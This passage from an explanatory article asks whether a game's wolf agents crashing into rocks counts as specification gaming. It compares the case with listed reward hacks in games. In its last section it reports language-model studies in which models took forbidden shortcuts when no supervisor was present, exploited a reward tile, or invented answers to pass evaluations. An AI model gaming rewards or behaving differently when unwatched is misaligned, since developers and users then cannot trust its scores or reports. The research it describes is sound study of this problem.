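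Victoria Krakovna, the article's first author, has kept a public list of examples since April 2018. When she introduced it, she conceded that the category was somewhat vague, but said it referred particularly to "behaviors that are clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Crashing was certainly suboptimal, but whether it was a hack is a matter of judgement. The wolves' policy did exploit something the designers had overlooked, which was that a crash was penalised less than a long chase. But a hack usually gets an agent something it could not easily get by doing the task as intended, and the wolves gained nothing by crashing.

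Two other definitions give a clearer answer. In an essay on the difficulties of deep reinforcement learning, Irpan (2018) takes reward hacking to imply a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer intended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation and the developers or users did not intend it. The wolves meet neither definition because their score was low.

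In Irpan's experience, reward hacking is the exception, and an agent far more often gets stuck in a poor local optimum because it has explored too much or too little. His example is HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that ended up moving forward on its back. He guesses that the agent first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, and then that a backflip earned slightly more. By that point, learning to move along upside down was easier than learning to get up and run. The wolves probably got stuck in a similar way.

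Irpan also gives a reason not to blame the scoring for one bad result. He trained an agent ten times to balance a pendulum, a very simple task with a reward that rises steadily as the pendulum approaches the vertical. Only the random numbers differed between runs, yet three failed. Random variation could also explain the single disappointing first stage of training that Sdust described.

### Who has used the wolves as an example

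Ding is the only writer known to have presented the wolves as an example of this problem. The subtitle of ChinAI's main issue about the wolves calls the game "a misspecified AI system". Web searches in English and Chinese found no paper, course or book that uses the case.

The two best-known English collections do not include it either. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an April 2024 copy of Krakovna's list, has 62 entries, none about the wolves. Gwern Branwen's list, part of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, had no entry about them in April 2026.

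This does not mean that either of them considered and rejected the case. Krakovna has said that other people did the hard work of finding examples, and that she spent only about ten hours on the list in its early years. She checks whether each submission is specification gaming or merely surprising behaviour, but someone has to submit it first. The lack of a published paper would not have ruled the wolves out. One entry comes from a comment on the forum Hacker News, and another from a tweet about a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, whose owner rewarded speed and penalized bumps. The Roomba learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. Krakovna also lists the digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" under test, and partly credits Muehlhauser, whose article led Ding to the Zhihu thread.

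The few English accounts of the wolves can mislead. Near the top of the main ChinAI issue, Ding writes that the wolf learned to run into a rock "after many rounds of training", but further down he reports Sdust's view that the rounds were too few. Repeating only the first statement gives the impression that crashing was the end result of long training, when it was an early stage that ended with more training. Ding's shorter note in March gives the same impression because it leaves out the later training.

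Stories like this easily lose such details. Branwen traces one about a neural network that appeared to tell wolves from dogs but was detecting snow in the background of the photographs. The researchers had trained the faulty network on purpose, to find out whether people would notice the flaw, but a writer retold the story in 2017 as if the flaw were an accident.

### Two earlier cases of dying early

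The closest precedent is in Irpan's essay, where the room-navigating agent learned to walk out of bounds and finish on 0 rather than stay and risk a negative total. It is unclear whether 0 was the best score available. Irpan writes that positive reward was "too hard to achieve", which suggests that a more skilled agent could have finished above 0 by staying. However, he gives no point values and had not seen a video of the agent, so even the best route through the room may have lost points on average. In that case, leaving was the best policy, and more training would only have made the agent leave sooner.

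The room's designer made a more obvious mistake than the wolves' designers, who at least penalized crashing. If there had been no penalty for hitting a rock, a wolf that had 20 seconds to hunt and could make a catch after 10 would have needed an 18% chance of success to make a chase worthwhile, twice the chance it needed with the one-point penalty.

The *Road Runner* case is better documented. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues (2017) trained agents on this video game, in which a bird earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote chasing it. Dying on purpose to replay part of the first level is worthwhile only because the second level takes a long time to master.

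Here too, dying helped only a weak learner, since a player who could handle the second level would do better to continue. Krakovna still includes the case on her list, explaining that the agent kills itself "to avoid losing in level 2". This is the best argument for counting the wolves as well. If dying can be specification gaming in *Road Runner* even though it helps only a poor player, the wolves can't be excluded just because better ones stopped crashing.

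The cases still differ in two ways. The *Road Runner* agent gained points by dying, through a quirk in how the game restarts, while the wolf only reduced its losses. The *Road Runner* trick also took some skill, and it came back with more training. Saunders and colleagues had a person block moves that would lose a life on the first level, then trained a neural network to take over the blocking. Deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames of play, the agent found that it could go along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocking network apparently failed to detect the danger in this unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the network's training examples and retrained it, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

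Programs also gain from other deaths on Krakovna's list. In *Q\*bert*, a program lures an opponent off a cliff by jumping first, and earns enough points for an extra life, so it can repeat the move forever. In *Bubble Bobble*, another program dies to reappear in a more useful place. The wolf gained no such advantage by crashing, so its crash looks less like a hack than any of these deaths.

### Gaming and incapacity in language models

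Researchers now study the same question in language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts nine small grid games, the AI Safety Gridworlds, into text. In some of the games, the observed reward the agent receives can differ from a hidden score that measures what the designers want. A high observed reward with a low hidden score suggests gaming, while low scores on both suggest a lack of ability. In the other games the two scores are identical, so there is no gap to exploit. Çağatan and Zhao tested four larger models without special training, over 100 episodes each. They then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), on four of the games.

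| Game | What the trained models did | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor (14 billion) | Took a forbidden short cut when no supervisor was present | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race (7 and 14 billion) | Stepped on and off one arrow tile instead of completing laps | about 22 | about 0 |
| Island Navigation (14 billion, best run) | Walked to the goal | about 45 | same as observed |
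| Island Navigation (up to 7 billion) | Walked into the water | low | same as observed |

Absent Supervisor is a clear case of gaming, since 40 is roughly the highest observed reward possible. Boat Race is close to a clear case. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger model that did complete laps, averaged an observed reward of only 24, with a hidden score of 48, so the trained models had little incentive in points to stop stepping back and forth.

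Island Navigation closely resembles the wolf game. The agent loses a point for every step, and the episode ends when it reaches either the goal or the water. The smaller models learned to head for the water because drowning early lost them fewer points than wandering. Çağatan and Zhao found that these models had also mistaken the water for the goal, probably because both end the episode. The four larger models, with no training on the game, averaged between 43.7 and 46, about the maximum. The smaller models therefore drowned because they lacked ability, and the wolves seem to have crashed for the same reason. In Absent Supervisor, greater ability did not close the gap between observed reward and hidden score. GPT-5-mini, which was nearly perfect on Island Navigation, averaged an observed reward of 28 and a hidden score of 13.

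The island results also weaken Sdust's remedy as general advice. The smaller models' scores rose a little in training and then levelled off, and only one of the three 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the goal. More precise feedback on individual steps made no difference, because the models never tried the better route and so had no examples of it to learn from. The wolves, by contrast, must have kept catching the occasional sheep, which gave them some successes to learn from.

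A good hidden score can be misleading too. In a game about whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 on the hidden measure, about the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

Specification gaming was still common in the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested in eight settings, such as customer service, sales and programming. All the leading models gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%. Telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness, or letting it give up on an impossible task, reduced gaming but did not eliminate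 it.

Some of the increase after training may reflect greater ability. In one setting, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file for one task is empty, and the model games the evaluation by inventing an answer to that task. Before the reasoning training, models sometimes did not get far enough to cheat.
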